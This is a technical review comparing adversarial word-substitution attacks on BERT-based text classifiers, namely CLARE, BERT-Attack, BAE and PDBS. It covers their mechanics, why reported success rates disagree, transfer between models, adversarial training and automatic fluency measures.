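Li, Zhang and colleagues illustrate the three actions with a news story that begins "Amit Yoran, the government's cybersecurity chief, abruptly resigned yesterday". TextFooler can't attack the word "cybersecurity" because its synonym table doesn't contain it. Neither can PWWS, an older attack that takes its synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. CLARE can, because it predicts candidates from the context instead of looking the word up. The candidates in this table come from Li, Zhang and colleagues. The probabilities in the last column are invented, for a case where the correct class is "science and technology" and the victim model gave it a probability of 0.90 before the attack.

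| Action | Text with the mask | Candidates | Lowest probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | the government's □ chief | security, surveillance, cryptography, intelligence, encryption | 0.61, with "intelligence" |
| Insert | the government's cybersecurity □ chief | technology, defense, intelligence, program, project | 0.58, with "defense" |
| Merge | the government's □ | chief, consultant, administrator, scientist, secretary | 0.41, with "secretary" |

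Some candidates change the meaning much more than others. "Security" is a broader word for the same job, and Merge with "chief" only deletes "cybersecurity", but "secretary" gives Yoran a different post. With these numbers, the scores are −0.61, −0.58 and −0.41, so CLARE would keep the merge into "secretary" and discard the other two actions at this position, along with the harmless merge into "chief".

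Suppose this is also the best action in the text. CLARE applies it, and the victim model now gives "science and technology" 0.41 and "world news" 0.38. The prediction hasn't changed, so CLARE takes the next action on its list, which replaces "government" with "president". The victim model switches to "world news", and the attack returns a story about "the president's secretary".

### Edits that do not fit together

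That invented result shows a weakness in computing edits separately. "The president's cybersecurity chief" would have been a reasonable variation on the original, but once "secretary" replaces "cybersecurity chief", the same edit produces a phrase that suggests an office assistant. CLARE computed both edits in parallel from the original text, so the masked language model never evaluated the two together. The similarity check also misses the combination, since it compares the original with a version that contains only one edit.

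The same pattern appears in a real CLARE output that Liu and colleagues print, for a passage about Hercule Poirot. The attack changed "and yet go to the chemist's shop" to "and instead purposefully wandered to the chemist's shop". With one action per position, CLARE probably inserted "instead" after "and", replaced "yet" with "purposefully" and replaced "go" with "wandered". Each replacement makes sense without the other, as in "and purposefully go to" and "and yet wandered to", but "purposefully wandered" is contradictory because wandering means moving without a purpose.

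Li, Zhang and colleagues give a stranger example, a baseball report whose opening "LOS ANGELES" became "Milwaukee NEXT". They don't explain the change. Mismatches like this would be expected when neighbouring edits are chosen independently, though a single poor prediction could also have caused this one. The limit of one action per position can't prevent mismatches between neighbouring edits, because the edits are at different positions.

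BERT-Attack shares this weakness, but BAE does not, because it predicts from the text as changed so far.

### What separates CLARE from BERT-Attack and BAE

| | BERT-Attack | BAE | CLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits | Replace | Replace, insert | Replace, insert, merge |
| Original word during prediction | Visible | Masked | Masked |
| Text used for prediction | Original | As changed so far | Original |
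| Candidates per position | Top 48 | Top 50 | All above the two thresholds |
| Order of positions | By masking each word | By deleting each word | By the best finished edit |

Li, Zhang and colleagues describe BERT-Attack as similar to CLARE with only the Replace action. As the table shows, the two attacks also differ in whether the masked language model receives the original word and in how they choose where to change the text.

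The choice of position may matter as much as the extra actions. BERT-Attack and BAE rank the words before generating any candidates. They can therefore try to replace an influential word for which no candidate passes the filters. They can also overlook a word that seems unimportant when deleted, even though one particular replacement would change the prediction. CLARE avoids both errors by ranking edits with the new word already in place, but this takes many queries.

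CLARE and BAE differ even more on insertion. BAE decides where to insert by deleting existing words to see how much the victim model relies on each one, which is only indirect evidence of how adding a word next to that word would affect the prediction. CLARE tests insertions after every token and compares them directly with one another and with replacements.

TextAttack's version of CLARE differs somewhat from the original. It sets the minimum probability at 0.005 only for Merge. The minimum is 0.0005 for Replace, and Insert has none, so the library tests the fit of inserted words less strictly than Li, Zhang and colleagues intended, though each action takes at most 50 candidates. The library also exempts stop words and skips the similarity check for texts shorter than the 15-word window.

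### What each action contributes

Li, Zhang and colleagues measured the value of each action by rerunning the attack on 1,000 AG News stories with only that action allowed. The first version of their paper, from 2020, and the final version, from 2021, give different figures.

| Actions allowed | Success, final version (%) | Success, first version (%) | Words changed, first version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
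| All three | 79.1 | 65.3 | 5.9 |
| Insert only | 68.1 | 59.4 | 6.9 |
| Replace only | 66.7 | 58.8 | 7.9 |
| Merge only | 47.2 | 21.0 | 6.2 |

The actions rank in the same order in both versions, but the sizes of the differences changed. Merge's success rate when used alone more than doubled between versions, and the gain from combining the actions grew from 5.9 points over Insert alone to 11.0. The ranking is therefore more reliable than any single difference. The 1.4-point gap between Insert and Replace is too small to mean much, since it amounts to about a dozen stories.

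Merge does worst partly because it applies only to two-word noun phrases, which are limited in number, whereas Replace and Insert can be used almost anywhere in a text. Some of the advantage of combining the actions may also come from trying more edits, as in Garg and Ramakrishnan's comparison of replacing with inserting. But the full attack needed fewer changes per text than any single action, so the extra attempts did find more effective edits.

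The actions fall mostly on nouns. The table lists the three most common targets for each action, with their share of that action's edits.

| Replace | Insert, between | Merge |
|---|---|---|
| Noun, 64% | Noun and noun, 12% | Adjective and noun, 31% |
| Adjective, 17% | Adjective and noun, 10% | Noun and noun, 22% |
| Verb, 7% | Noun and verb, 9% | Determiner and noun, 12% |

A determiner is a word such as "the" or "a", so merging "the chipmaker" into "Qualcomm" belongs in the last row. The Merge column partly reflects the rule that restricts Merge to noun phrases. Li, Zhang and colleagues support this rule by pointing out that about 48% of insertions are inside noun phrases. That seems a weak argument, because the places where inserting a word fools the classifier need not be the places where merging two words keeps the sentence grammatical.

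The percentages also don't prove that CLARE prefers nouns. News stories contain many nouns, and we can't tell whether 64% is high without knowing the share of each part of speech in the original texts. The figures still matter for meaning, because nouns name the people, companies and things that a text is about, and changing them often changes the facts even where the sentence remains fluent. In one of the CLARE outputs that Liu and colleagues print, a business story about "Federated Department Stores" became one about "Federated Department Apple Stores", although Apple had nothing to do with the news. The classifier moved the story to science and technology.

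### The same actions with a wider search

Liu and colleagues changed how CLARE searches but kept its three actions, language model and both thresholds. They call their version PDBS, for "probability difference guided beam search".

CLARE follows a single sequence of edits, whereas PDBS uses a beam search that keeps ten partly changed texts at once. At each step, PDBS builds new edits for each text, takes the ten best for each, and keeps the ten best of the resulting hundred texts. Like BAE, it computes those edits from the text as changed so far.

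PDBS also changes the score. CLARE looks only at the probability of the correct class, while PDBS subtracts from it the probability of the strongest rival:

d(a) = P(y | a(x)) − max P(y′ | a(x)), over all wrong classes y′

Another way to score an edit is to subtract the highest probability among the other classes from the probability of the correct class. A lower score is better, and a score below zero means the prediction has changed. Suppose a classifier has four classes. One edit leaves the correct class at 0.40 and each of the others at 0.20. Another leaves the correct class at 0.45 and one other class at 0.43. CLARE would choose the first edit because 0.40 is lower than 0.45, but the second is closer to changing the prediction, with a difference of 0.02 rather than 0.20. With only two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so both scores rank the edits in the same order.

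With up to 20 steps allowed for each attack, Liu and colleagues could separate the effects of the search and the score:

| Attack | AG News: success (%) | AG News: words changed (%) | MNLI: success (%) | MNLI: words changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | 79.1 | 6.1 | 88.1 | 7.5 |
| Beam search with CLARE's score | 88.1 | 7.8 | 93.2 | 4.6 |
| Beam search with the new score | 93.5 | 9.2 | 98.9 | 4.8 |

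On AG News, the new search raised the success rate by 9.0 points and the new score raised it by another 5.4. The attack also changed more words, perhaps because the additional successes were on stories that are harder to attack. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues limited PDBS to 10 steps, which lowered its success rate on AG News to 87.7% and the share of words it changed to 6.0%. On Yelp reviews, the success rate rose from CLARE's 79.7% to 99.2%. The new score can't have contributed to that increase because the Yelp data has only two classes.

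The improvement comes partly from recomputing the edits after each change and partly from keeping several texts at each step. When Liu and colleagues kept one text instead of ten but still recomputed the edits, success on AG News fell by 17.6 points. Many of CLARE's failures on AG News were due to its search, since the same three actions and thresholds were enough to fool the classifier on most of the stories where CLARE failed.

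Fresh predictions do not guarantee good English either. On the Poirot passage, PDBS needed only two edits, compared with CLARE's six. One changed "go" to "proceeded", which fits, but the other changed "how he managed to prove his alibi" to the ungrammatical "how hard he managed to prove his alibi".

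## Attack experiments: success rates and why they disagree

Published success rates for the same attack on the same dataset can differ by 25 points or more. Some papers also give the victim model's accuracy before and after the attack instead of a success rate. Because an attack starts only from texts that the victim model classifies correctly, the conversion is

success rate = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

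If an attack lowers a classifier's accuracy from 94.2% to 10.6%, the classifier has lost 88.7% of its correct answers, which is the attack's success rate on the texts it tried.

### The three original experiments

Li, Ma and colleagues tested BERT-Attack on fine-tuned BERT classifiers, using 1,000 test texts from most datasets. In the table, "Fake" is a set of news articles to be classified as genuine or fake. The rows for SNLI and MNLI, two natural language inference datasets, show attacks on the hypothesis. Each cell in the last two columns gives accuracy after the attack, the share of words changed and the number of queries per text.

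| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before (%) | BERT-Attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 885 | 97.8 | 15.5%, 1.1%, 1,558 | 19.3%, 11.7%, 4,403 |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 90.9 | 11.4%, 4.4%, 454 | 13.6%, 6.1%, 1,134 |
| Yelp reviews | 157 | 95.6 | 5.1%, 4.1%, 273 | 6.6%, 12.8%, 743 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2 | 10.6%, 15.4%, 213 | 12.5%, 22.0%, 357 |
| MNLI | 11 | 85.1 | 7.9%, 8.8%, 19 | 9.6%, 15.2%, 78 |
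| SNLI | 8 | 89.4 | 7.4%, 12.4%, 16 | 4.0%, 18.5%, 60 |

BERT-Attack left the classifier with lower accuracy than TextFooler did on every dataset except SNLI, but never by more than four points. It had a much larger advantage in how few words it changed and how few queries it made. On the film reviews, it used nearly half of its 454 queries to rank the words, because it masks each word once to score it.

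The modification rates range from 1.1% on the long fake news articles to 15.4% on AG News, but the number of words changed varies much less. The attack changes roughly ten words in a fake news article, nine in a film review, six in a Yelp review and seven in an AG News story. A low percentage therefore reflects the length of the text more than how little the attack needed to change.

Garg and Ramakrishnan tested BAE on seven datasets of much shorter texts. The Amazon, Yelp and IMDB test sets had only 100 texts each, and the victim models for these datasets were trained on 900 examples. The table gives the accuracy of the BERT classifier. BAE-R replaces words, and BAE-R+I replaces and inserts them.

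| Dataset | Test texts | Average words | Before (%) | TextFooler (%) | BAE-R (%) | BAE-R+I (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100 | 10 | 96.0 | 30.0 | 36.0 | 14.0 |
| Yelp | 100 | 12 | 95.0 | 27.0 | 31.0 | 12.0 |
| IMDB | 100 | 18 | 85.0 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 16.0 |
| MR | 1,067 | 20 | 85.3 | 30.7 | 44.1 | 19.2 |
| MPQA | 1,060 | 3 | 90.7 | 36.2 | 43.9 | 24.3 |
| Subj | 1,000 | 23 | 97.0 | 69.5 | 77.2 | 58.5 |
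| TREC | 500 | 8 | 97.6 | 42.8 | 37.2 | 20.2 |

Garg and Ramakrishnan describe their attacks as almost always stronger than TextFooler. Against BERT, this claim depends on the modes that insert words, because BAE-R, the mode most like TextFooler, was weaker than TextFooler on six of the seven datasets. The three small test sets have only 100 texts each, which gives a margin of error of up to ten points either way, so TextFooler's four-point lead over BAE-R on Yelp is weak evidence. Its 13-point lead on MR, which has 1,000 texts, is much stronger evidence.

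The paper doesn't report query counts, and it varies the maximum share of words an attack can change. On TREC, where half of a question is only three or four words, the classifiers resisted the attacks fairly well when the limit was 20% or less. Raising the limit beyond 40% to 50% didn't make the attacks more effective.

Li, Zhang and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers with CLARE on 1,000 texts per dataset, none longer than 100 tokens, and ran TextFooler and BERT-Attack on the same victim models. They report success rates directly, but no query counts. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the share of words changed for four of their eight datasets. SST-2 contains short sentences from film reviews, and DBpedia contains encyclopedia entries in 14 classes.

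| Dataset | TextFooler (%) | BERT-Attack (%) | CLARE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 77.0 (16.6) | 71.8 (10.7) | 79.7 (10.3) |
| AG News | 56.1 (23.3) | 63.4 (7.9) | 79.1 (6.1) |
| SST-2 | 89.8 (14.9) | 87.8 (8.1) | 97.8 (7.5) |
| DBpedia | 56.2 (24.9) | 60.7 (9.1) | 65.8 (7.0) |

CLARE had the highest success rate on every dataset, but its lead over the next-best attack ranged from under 3 percentage points on Yelp to almost 16 on AG News. Much of the AG News lead comes from CLARE's Insert and Merge actions. With only the Replace action, CLARE succeeded on 66.7% of the stories, close enough to BERT-Attack's 63.4% that the choice of texts could explain the difference.

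### BERT-Attack on AG News: 89%, 63% or 79%

The BERT-Attack paper implies a success rate of 89% on AG News, but Li, Zhang and colleagues measured 63%. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) got 79% in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, which reran four attacks to study whether the replacements keep the meaning. With about 950 attacked texts in each run, chance explains differences of three or four points, but not the 16 points between 63% and 79%.

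TextFooler is a useful control because all three teams ran it as well. The first row of this table is computed from accuracies.

| Run | AG News: BERT-Attack (%) | AG News: TextFooler (%) | Yelp: BERT-Attack (%) | Yelp: TextFooler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Ma and colleagues | 88.7 | 86.7 | 94.7 | 93.1 |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | 63.4 | 56.1 | 71.8 | 77.0 |
| Hauser and colleagues | 79.4 | 85.0 | 93.5 | 90.5 |

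The low figures all come from the CLARE experiments. Li, Zhang and colleagues used the BERT-Attack designers' own published code, which rules out a faulty reimplementation. But they gave every attack CLARE's similarity check, which rejects candidates during the search, whereas BERT-Attack normally checks only the finished text. The other figures are consistent with a stricter filter. On AG News, the average sentence similarity was 0.71, against 0.63 in the original paper, and the share of words changed fell from 15.4% to 7.9%. Part of that fall may be a selection effect, since Li, Zhang and colleagues averaged over successful attacks only, and attacks that need many changes are the most likely to fail.

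The added filter can't be the whole explanation, because TextFooler always had one and its success rate on AG News still fell by 31 points. Preprocessing may also contribute. TextFooler's designers removed punctuation, but Li, Zhang and colleagues found that this made the victim models easier to fool, so they kept all punctuation in both training and attacks. BERT-Attack's designers used the same test samples as TextFooler's, so their AG News texts may also have lacked punctuation, although the film reviews printed in their paper still have it. None of these papers measures how much removing punctuation changes the success rate.

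Limiting text length is unlikely to have lowered Li, Zhang and colleagues' success rate by 23 points. AG News stories are short enough that a limit of 100 tokens excludes few of them. For Yelp, Hauser and colleagues kept only reviews of fewer than 80 words, about half the average length in the original experiment, and their success rate was within two points of the original.

The nine-point gap between Hauser and colleagues' result and the original is harder to explain. They used the TextAttack library with 48 candidates per position, a limit of 40% on the words changed and a minimum sentence similarity of 0.2, which excludes very little. Those settings match what Li, Ma and colleagues, who designed BERT-Attack, told the library's developers. The gap may come from how the library handles words that BERT splits into pieces, since it keeps the first combinations it generates rather than the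 best. News stories are full of rare names, which BERT often splits, and this might explain why the attack did worse than the original on AG News but not on Yelp. However, when Li, Ma and colleagues skipped split words altogether, the attack lost only two or three points on the two datasets they tried, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Results can also differ because experiments use different numbers of candidates. Li, Ma and colleagues found that BERT-Attack succeeds more often with more candidates. In a test on film reviews, they also discarded candidates to which BERT gave low scores. This reduced the number of queries from 454 to 440 and left the classifier with 12.4% accuracy instead of 11.4%. TextAttack has lowered its default to eight candidates, so anyone who runs its version of BERT-Attack with the default settings is testing a weaker attack than Hauser and colleagues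 did.

Morris and colleagues cited problems like these as a reason for building TextAttack, because small details missing from publications make results hard to replicate and comparisons hard to trust. A shared library makes these details consistent, but the settings it uses can still be wrong.

The disagreement also affects which attack looks stronger. BERT-Attack beat TextFooler on AG News in two of the three runs and lost in the third. On Yelp it lost in a different run. These results do not sufficiently support the claim that contextual candidates make an attack more successful than a fixed synonym source.

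Success rates are also a poor guide to quality. On AG News, the highest rate that Li, Zhang and colleagues report against a BERT classifier trained on the full data is 95.7%. It comes from a version of CLARE that ignores the masked language model's probabilities, draws 200 tokens at random for each mask and keeps those that pass the similarity check. This version has more ways to change the classifier's prediction because it doesn't check whether a word fits the sentence.

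### BAE: 14% or 67%

In the same runs, Hauser and colleagues found that BAE succeeded on only 14.3% of AG News stories and 31.5% of Yelp reviews, compared with 79.4% and 93.5% for BERT-Attack against the same classifiers. These results contradict Li, Zhang and colleagues, who left BAE out of their comparison because they said it performed about as well as BERT-Attack.

The BAE paper has no AG News experiment. On Yelp, its figures for BAE-R imply a success rate of 67%, more than double the later result from Hauser and colleagues, but the two Yelp datasets are very different. Garg and Ramakrishnan used 100 single sentences that averaged 12 words, and a victim model trained on 900 examples, while Hauser and colleagues attacked 1,000 whole reviews.

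They suggest a different reason for BAE's weakness, its demand for a sentence similarity of 0.936, against 0.2 for BERT-Attack. BAE's paper gives the threshold as 0.8. The higher number comes from TextAttack, whose developers were trying to reproduce an error in older code. Angular similarity, which is an alternative to the cosine, is 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two vectors in radians. According to TextAttack, TextFooler's code leaves out the division by π and computes 1 − θ. BAE's code was built on TextFooler's, so a threshold of 0.8 there would mean an angle of at most 0.2 radians. The corresponding angular similarity is

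1 − 0.2/π = 0.936

The arithmetic is right, but the BAE recipe then applies 0.936 as a minimum cosine. An angle of 0.2 radians has a cosine of 0.980. For TextFooler, where the equivalent limit is 0.5 radians, Hauser and colleagues did convert the angle and arrived at a cosine of 0.878. For BAE they used the library's figure as it stood. This leaves three possible thresholds:

| Reading of the threshold | Minimum cosine | Largest angle |
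|---|---|---|
| 0.8 as a cosine, as in BAE's paper | 0.800 | 36.9° |
| 0.936 as a cosine, as in TextAttack | 0.936 | 20.6° |
| 0.8 as TextFooler's code would compute it | 0.980 | 11.5° |

The rerun was stricter than the paper's description but, if the developers were right about the code, more lenient than the original program. So the change from 0.8 to 0.936 does not by itself explain the lower success rate.

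The length of the texts probably explains more. The original program's similarity filter was practically off for texts shorter than 15 words. BAE-R's success rates against BERT work out at 52% to 67% on the four datasets whose texts average 12 words or fewer, and 20% to 48% on the three with longer texts. Full AG News stories are longer still, and the filter applied to them throughout. The TextAttack version also compares each new text with the original, while BAE's own program compared it with the previous version.

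The MR dataset of short film reviews, which Garg and Ramakrishnan had also used, allows a fairer check. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) ran TextAttack's BAE on it against a BERT classifier of almost identical accuracy. They measured a success rate of 52.6%, and the original paper's figures imply 48.3%, a difference that chance could explain. Yoo and Qi's results on other datasets ranged from 37.8% on Yelp to 76.7% on SNLI, so a success rate for BAE means little without the dataset's name. The rate was 60.5% on full-length IMDB reviews, so long texts evidently don't always protect a classifier, perhaps because a 200-word review offers the attack many more places to try.

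OpenAttack includes a third version of BAE, which its developers adapted from BERT-Attack's code because the two attacks are so similar. This version keeps several features of BERT-Attack. It returns the first candidate that changes the prediction and generates every candidate from the original text, neither of which BAE itself does. It also ranks words by inserting an "unknown" marker after each one instead of deleting the word, and it stops once it has changed more than a fifth of the text, which allows three changes in a ten-word sentence.

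The program can also put the mask in the wrong place. It finds the position by counting words but inserts the mask into a list of word pieces, so if BERT has split any earlier word, the mask lands too far to the left and the candidates belong to a different position. OpenAttack also copied the 0.936 from TextAttack, so the doubtful conversion is now in both libraries.

### Is BERT a poor source of attacks on BERT?

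BAE-R was often less effective than TextFooler when the victim model was BERT. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that this is because the classifier and the masked language model had the same parameters before fine-tuning. Words that BERT predicts for a position may change the classifier's internal representation too little to change its output.

Their results on other victim models seem to support this, but there may be another explanation. BAE-R beat TextFooler in 13 of 14 comparisons against the word-LSTM and word-CNN, which share nothing with BERT. However, Garg and Ramakrishnan gave both networks counter-fitted embeddings as input, and TextFooler picks its synonyms from embeddings of the same kind. A replacement close to the original word in that space gives the network nearly the same input. That may be why TextFooler did badly against these two models, and if so, we can learn little from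 these results about BERT attacking BERT.

Li, Zhang and colleagues made a similar conjecture after running CLARE on AG News with three different masked language models. The victim model was always BERT.

| Source of candidates | Success (%) | Words changed (%) | Sentence similarity | Texts per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled RoBERTa | 79.1 | 6.1 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| RoBERTa | 79.3 | 6.3 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
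| BERT | 78.4 | 8.3 | 0.71 | 0.06 |

Attacks using BERT fooled the BERT classifier about as often as attacks using RoBERTa, but they had to change about a third more words. This fits a weak version of the conjecture, in which shared parameters make the attack less efficient but don't prevent it. It fits equally well with RoBERTa being the better language model. Distinguishing these explanations would require repeating the comparison on a RoBERTa classifier to see whether BERT then needs fewer changes than RoBERTa.

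Yoo and Qi come closer to such a test because they attacked both BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. Their fast attack, A2T, takes synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings. A variant, A2T-MLM, differs only in taking its candidates from BERT. Each cell gives the percentage success rate against BERT, then against RoBERTa.

| Attack | Candidates from | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | Embeddings | 42.9 / 34.3 | 20.9 / 18.6 | 25.4 / 19.9 | 53.3 / 48.4 |
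| A2T-MLM | BERT | 76.6 / 81.5 | 37.7 / 40.9 | 47.1 / 53.2 | 77.9 / 78.6 |
| BAE | BERT | 60.5 / 65.5 | 52.6 / 56.4 | 37.8 / 44.4 | 76.7 / 75.6 |
| TextFooler | Embeddings | 85.0 / 95.2 | 91.6 / 94.4 | 55.9 / 74.5 | 97.5 / 96.7 |

The first two rows match the conjecture. BERT was easier to fool than RoBERTa on all four datasets with synonyms from embeddings, and harder with candidates from BERT. TextFooler, in the last row, doesn't fit this pattern. It uses nothing from BERT, yet it also had more success against RoBERTa on three of the four datasets, and its margin was wider than BAE's on IMDB and Yelp.

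Yoo and Qi offer another explanation for the A2T-MLM results, which is that BERT often proposes words that change a text's correct label. RoBERTa, as the better classifier, is more likely to predict the new correct label, and the experiment counts that as a successful attack. A BERT classifier may keep predicting the old label and so appear robust. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain TextFooler's results well either. On this evidence, a BERT classifier has at most a slight advantage against candidate words from BERT. The newest victim model in any of these experiments is RoBERTa, released in 2019, so they don't show how well the attacks would work against classifiers built on later models.

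### Transfer between victim models

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a model that the attacker never queried. Transfer matters for measuring robustness because an error shared by several models suggests a weakness that isn't specific to one classifier. Li, Ma and colleagues tested for transfer by giving other models the texts that BERT-Attack had made against one model.

| Texts made against | Model tested | IMDB accuracy (%) | MNLI accuracy (%) |
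|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 86 | 43 |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 71 | 45 |
| BERT-base | Word-LSTM (IMDB) or ESIM (MNLI) | 78 | 59 |
| Word-LSTM (IMDB) or ESIM (MNLI) | BERT-base | 83 | 60 |

BERT-large is a bigger version of the BERT-base model used elsewhere, and ESIM is an older network for natural language inference. A direct attack cut BERT-large's accuracy on film reviews to 12.4%, but texts generated by attacking BERT-base left it at 86%. Most of BERT-Attack's successes on reviews therefore exploit weaknesses specific to the classifier it queried. The attack can still adapt to nearly any classifier. When it queried the word-LSTM directly, for instance, it cut accuracy on Yelp from 96.0% to 1.1%.

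On MNLI, the same texts roughly halved the accuracy of the other BERT model. Li, Ma and colleagues conclude that the samples are transferable in this task, but some substitutions may have changed the correct answer, which happens easily in natural language inference. Every competent model would then give the new answer, and the experiment would record each of them as fooled. High transfer is therefore ambiguous unless someone has checked the labels.

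### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds the altered texts from successful attacks, with their original labels, to a classifier's training data. When Li, Ma and colleagues tried it on MNLI, accuracy under BERT-Attack rose from 7.9% to 23.1%, while accuracy on unchanged texts fell from 85.1% to 84.6%. The attack still succeeded on about 73% of the inputs.

Li, Zhang and colleagues did the same with CLARE on AG News, for BERT and for TextCNN, a small network without pretrained embeddings. With the full training data, CLARE's success rate fell from 79.1% to 61.1% against BERT and from 92.7% to 82.4% against TextCNN, while accuracy on unaltered stories dropped by 0.2 and 0.5 points respectively. With a tenth of the data, the extra examples raised TextCNN's accuracy by 2.0 points, presumably because it had so little other training data, but CLARE's attacks still succeeded on 95.5% of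 the stories.

Both teams tested the trained classifier with the attack that had supplied the training examples. Yoo and Qi call improvement under those conditions "hardly surprising" and ask whether it carries over to other attacks. They trained classifiers for one epoch (a pass through the training data) on ordinary texts, then for three more with adversarial examples added. Before each of those three, they generated new examples by attacking about 20% of the data. To make this fast enough to be practical, their attack, A2T, ranks words by the gradient of the classifier's error, which takes one forward and one backward run instead of one query per word. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 film reviews, while TextFooler took 17,268.

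The table gives the success rates of BAE and TextFooler against BERT classifiers after ordinary training and after training with each version of A2T.

| Attack | Dataset | Ordinary training (%) | With A2T (%) | With A2T-MLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | IMDB | 60.5 | 46.7 | 52.4 |
| BAE | MR | 52.6 | 51.5 | 43.8 |
| BAE | Yelp | 37.8 | 34.4 | 31.3 |
| BAE | SNLI | 76.7 | 75.9 | 60.9 |
| TextFooler | IMDB | 85.0 | 66.0 | 88.2 |
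| TextFooler | MR | 91.6 | 90.6 | 89.0 |
| TextFooler | Yelp | 55.9 | 57.9 | 67.7 |
| TextFooler | SNLI | 97.5 | 92.2 | 94.1 |

Training on candidates from BERT protected better against BAE on three of the four datasets, which makes sense because BAE also gets its candidates from BERT. It helped less against TextFooler, and on Yelp it made the classifier noticeably easier to fool. Several of the other gains were only a point or two.

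The two versions differ more clearly in their effect on accuracy on unchanged texts. A2T-MLM lowered it in all eight combinations of model and dataset, most of all on SNLI, where BERT's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 87.9%. A2T raised it in six of the eight. Yoo and Qi infer that counter-fitted embeddings produce better adversarial examples than masked language models do. If a masked language model replaces "good" with "bad" and the review keeps its "positive" label, the classifier learns from a mislabelled example. The accuracy figures are only indirect evidence of whether substitutions preserve meaning, but they don't depend on a similarity score or on anyone's judgement of the sentences.

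Hauser and colleagues found that a classifier can gain much of the same protection without running an attack to generate training data. During training they replaced important words with random neighbours from counter-fitted embeddings, favouring the more distant ones. On AG News, this reduced TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4%, slightly better than the 56.2% they got by training on 103,026 texts that TextFooler had generated. On Yelp it reduced the rate from 90.5% to 29.8%, while training on TextFooler's output gave 95.1%. They suspect that the Yelp attacks made weak training material because the classifier was so easy to fool. Of those attacks, 26% differed from the original by only one or two words, compared with 11% on AG News.

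## Automatic measures of fluency

Li, Zhang and colleagues measured the fluency of CLARE's output by computing its perplexity with the small version of GPT-2, a left-to-right language model from 2019, and counting its grammatical errors with LanguageTool, an open-source proofreader. Both programs can easily score thousands of texts, whereas human ratings of naturalness cover only a few hundred.

### How GPT-2 perplexity reacts to a changed word

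Perplexity averages over every token in a text, so the effect of one odd word depends on the text's length. Suppose a replacement makes the whole text r times less probable under GPT-2 and leaves the number of tokens, n, the same. Then

new perplexity = old perplexity × r^(1/n)

If r is 1,000, the perplexity of a ten-token sentence doubles, while the perplexity of a 50-token news story rises by only 15%. The factor r includes more than the new word's probability, because an odd word can make the words after it harder to predict.

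Nothing in this calculation compares the changed text with the original. "The food was good" and "the food was bad", the pair that Garg and Ramakrishnan use to show how BERT can reverse a sentiment, are both ordinary English. Their perplexities need not be equal, but the difference reflects how common the words are in that position. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2 scores for a similar set of sentences:

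| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
| This film is goodd | 1,044.97 |

The misspelling raises perplexity far more than "bad" does, even though it keeps the meaning and "bad" reverses it. The first two sentences differ only in their last word, so GPT-2 must have given "bad" a probability roughly five to nine times lower than "good", depending on whether the calculation counts the first word. In a 50-token text, the same difference would raise perplexity by only 3% to 5%.

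Perplexity has faults even as a measure of fluency alone. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used a larger version of GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of text from carefully edited Wikipedia articles, which should all have been low. Most texts shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and the values became fairly stable only above 100 tokens. Removing the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280. Repeating the last ten tokens of each text, which makes it worse, cut the average from 412 to 36.

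Perplexity is sensitive to punctuation, which some attack experiments strip from the texts and others keep. Perplexities from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even on the same dataset.

A newer language model doesn't remove these faults. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, a 2026 study of methods for steering language models, computed perplexity with OLMo2-13B, a much larger model than GPT-2. In a small set of examples, a repetitive text and a well-formed but very simple one had the lowest perplexity. Another well-formed text, which used the word "carrot" in an unusual context, had the highest. A rare but correct synonym would presumably raise perplexity too. The measure therefore favors attacks that take their candidates from a language model, since such a model proposes predictable words.

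### Counting grammatical errors

LanguageTool checks English text against thousands of hand-written rules. According to Morris and colleagues, it also uses statistics to find uncommon word sequences and language-model perplexity to find commonly confused words, so it is not fully independent of perplexity as a measure of fluency. Researchers run it on the original and the altered text and calculate the difference between the two error counts.

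Morris and colleagues found that 50% of TextFooler's outputs contained more errors than the original texts. The share ranged from 20.1% on MNLI to 61.2% on Yelp, where the texts are longer and have more words to change. Some of the errors were types that people rarely make. The table gives error counts for 3,115 texts altered by TextFooler or an older genetic algorithm, and for their originals.

| Error | Example | In the originals | In the altered texts |
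|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb form after "can't" and similar verbs | i can't compares | 25 | 328 |
| "A" before a plural | a grates, lanky flick | 20 | 294 |
| Wrong verb form after "to" | want to knew | 2 | 123 |
| Missing "are" or "were" | we wanting | 3 | 112 |

All four errors involve a word in the wrong form. A synonym table can easily supply such a word, while a masked language model uses the neighbouring words to predict a substitute.

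A grammar checker misses replacements that are grammatical but sound unnatural. For example, TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which hardly anyone would write. A checker's rules can also fail on unusual formatting. Morris and colleagues note that LanguageTool has difficulty with the MR film reviews, which are all lower case with spaces around punctuation.

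Papers also count errors differently. Li, Zhang and colleagues report the number of errors added per text, while *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) divides that number by the length of the original text. Neither figure accounts for how many words the attack changed.

### CLARE's comparison

Li, Zhang and colleagues compared CLARE with BERT-Attack, TextFooler and a modified TextFooler that uses GPT-2 to discard synonyms that don't fit the sentence. For each attack, they averaged perplexity and the number of added errors over the successful examples.

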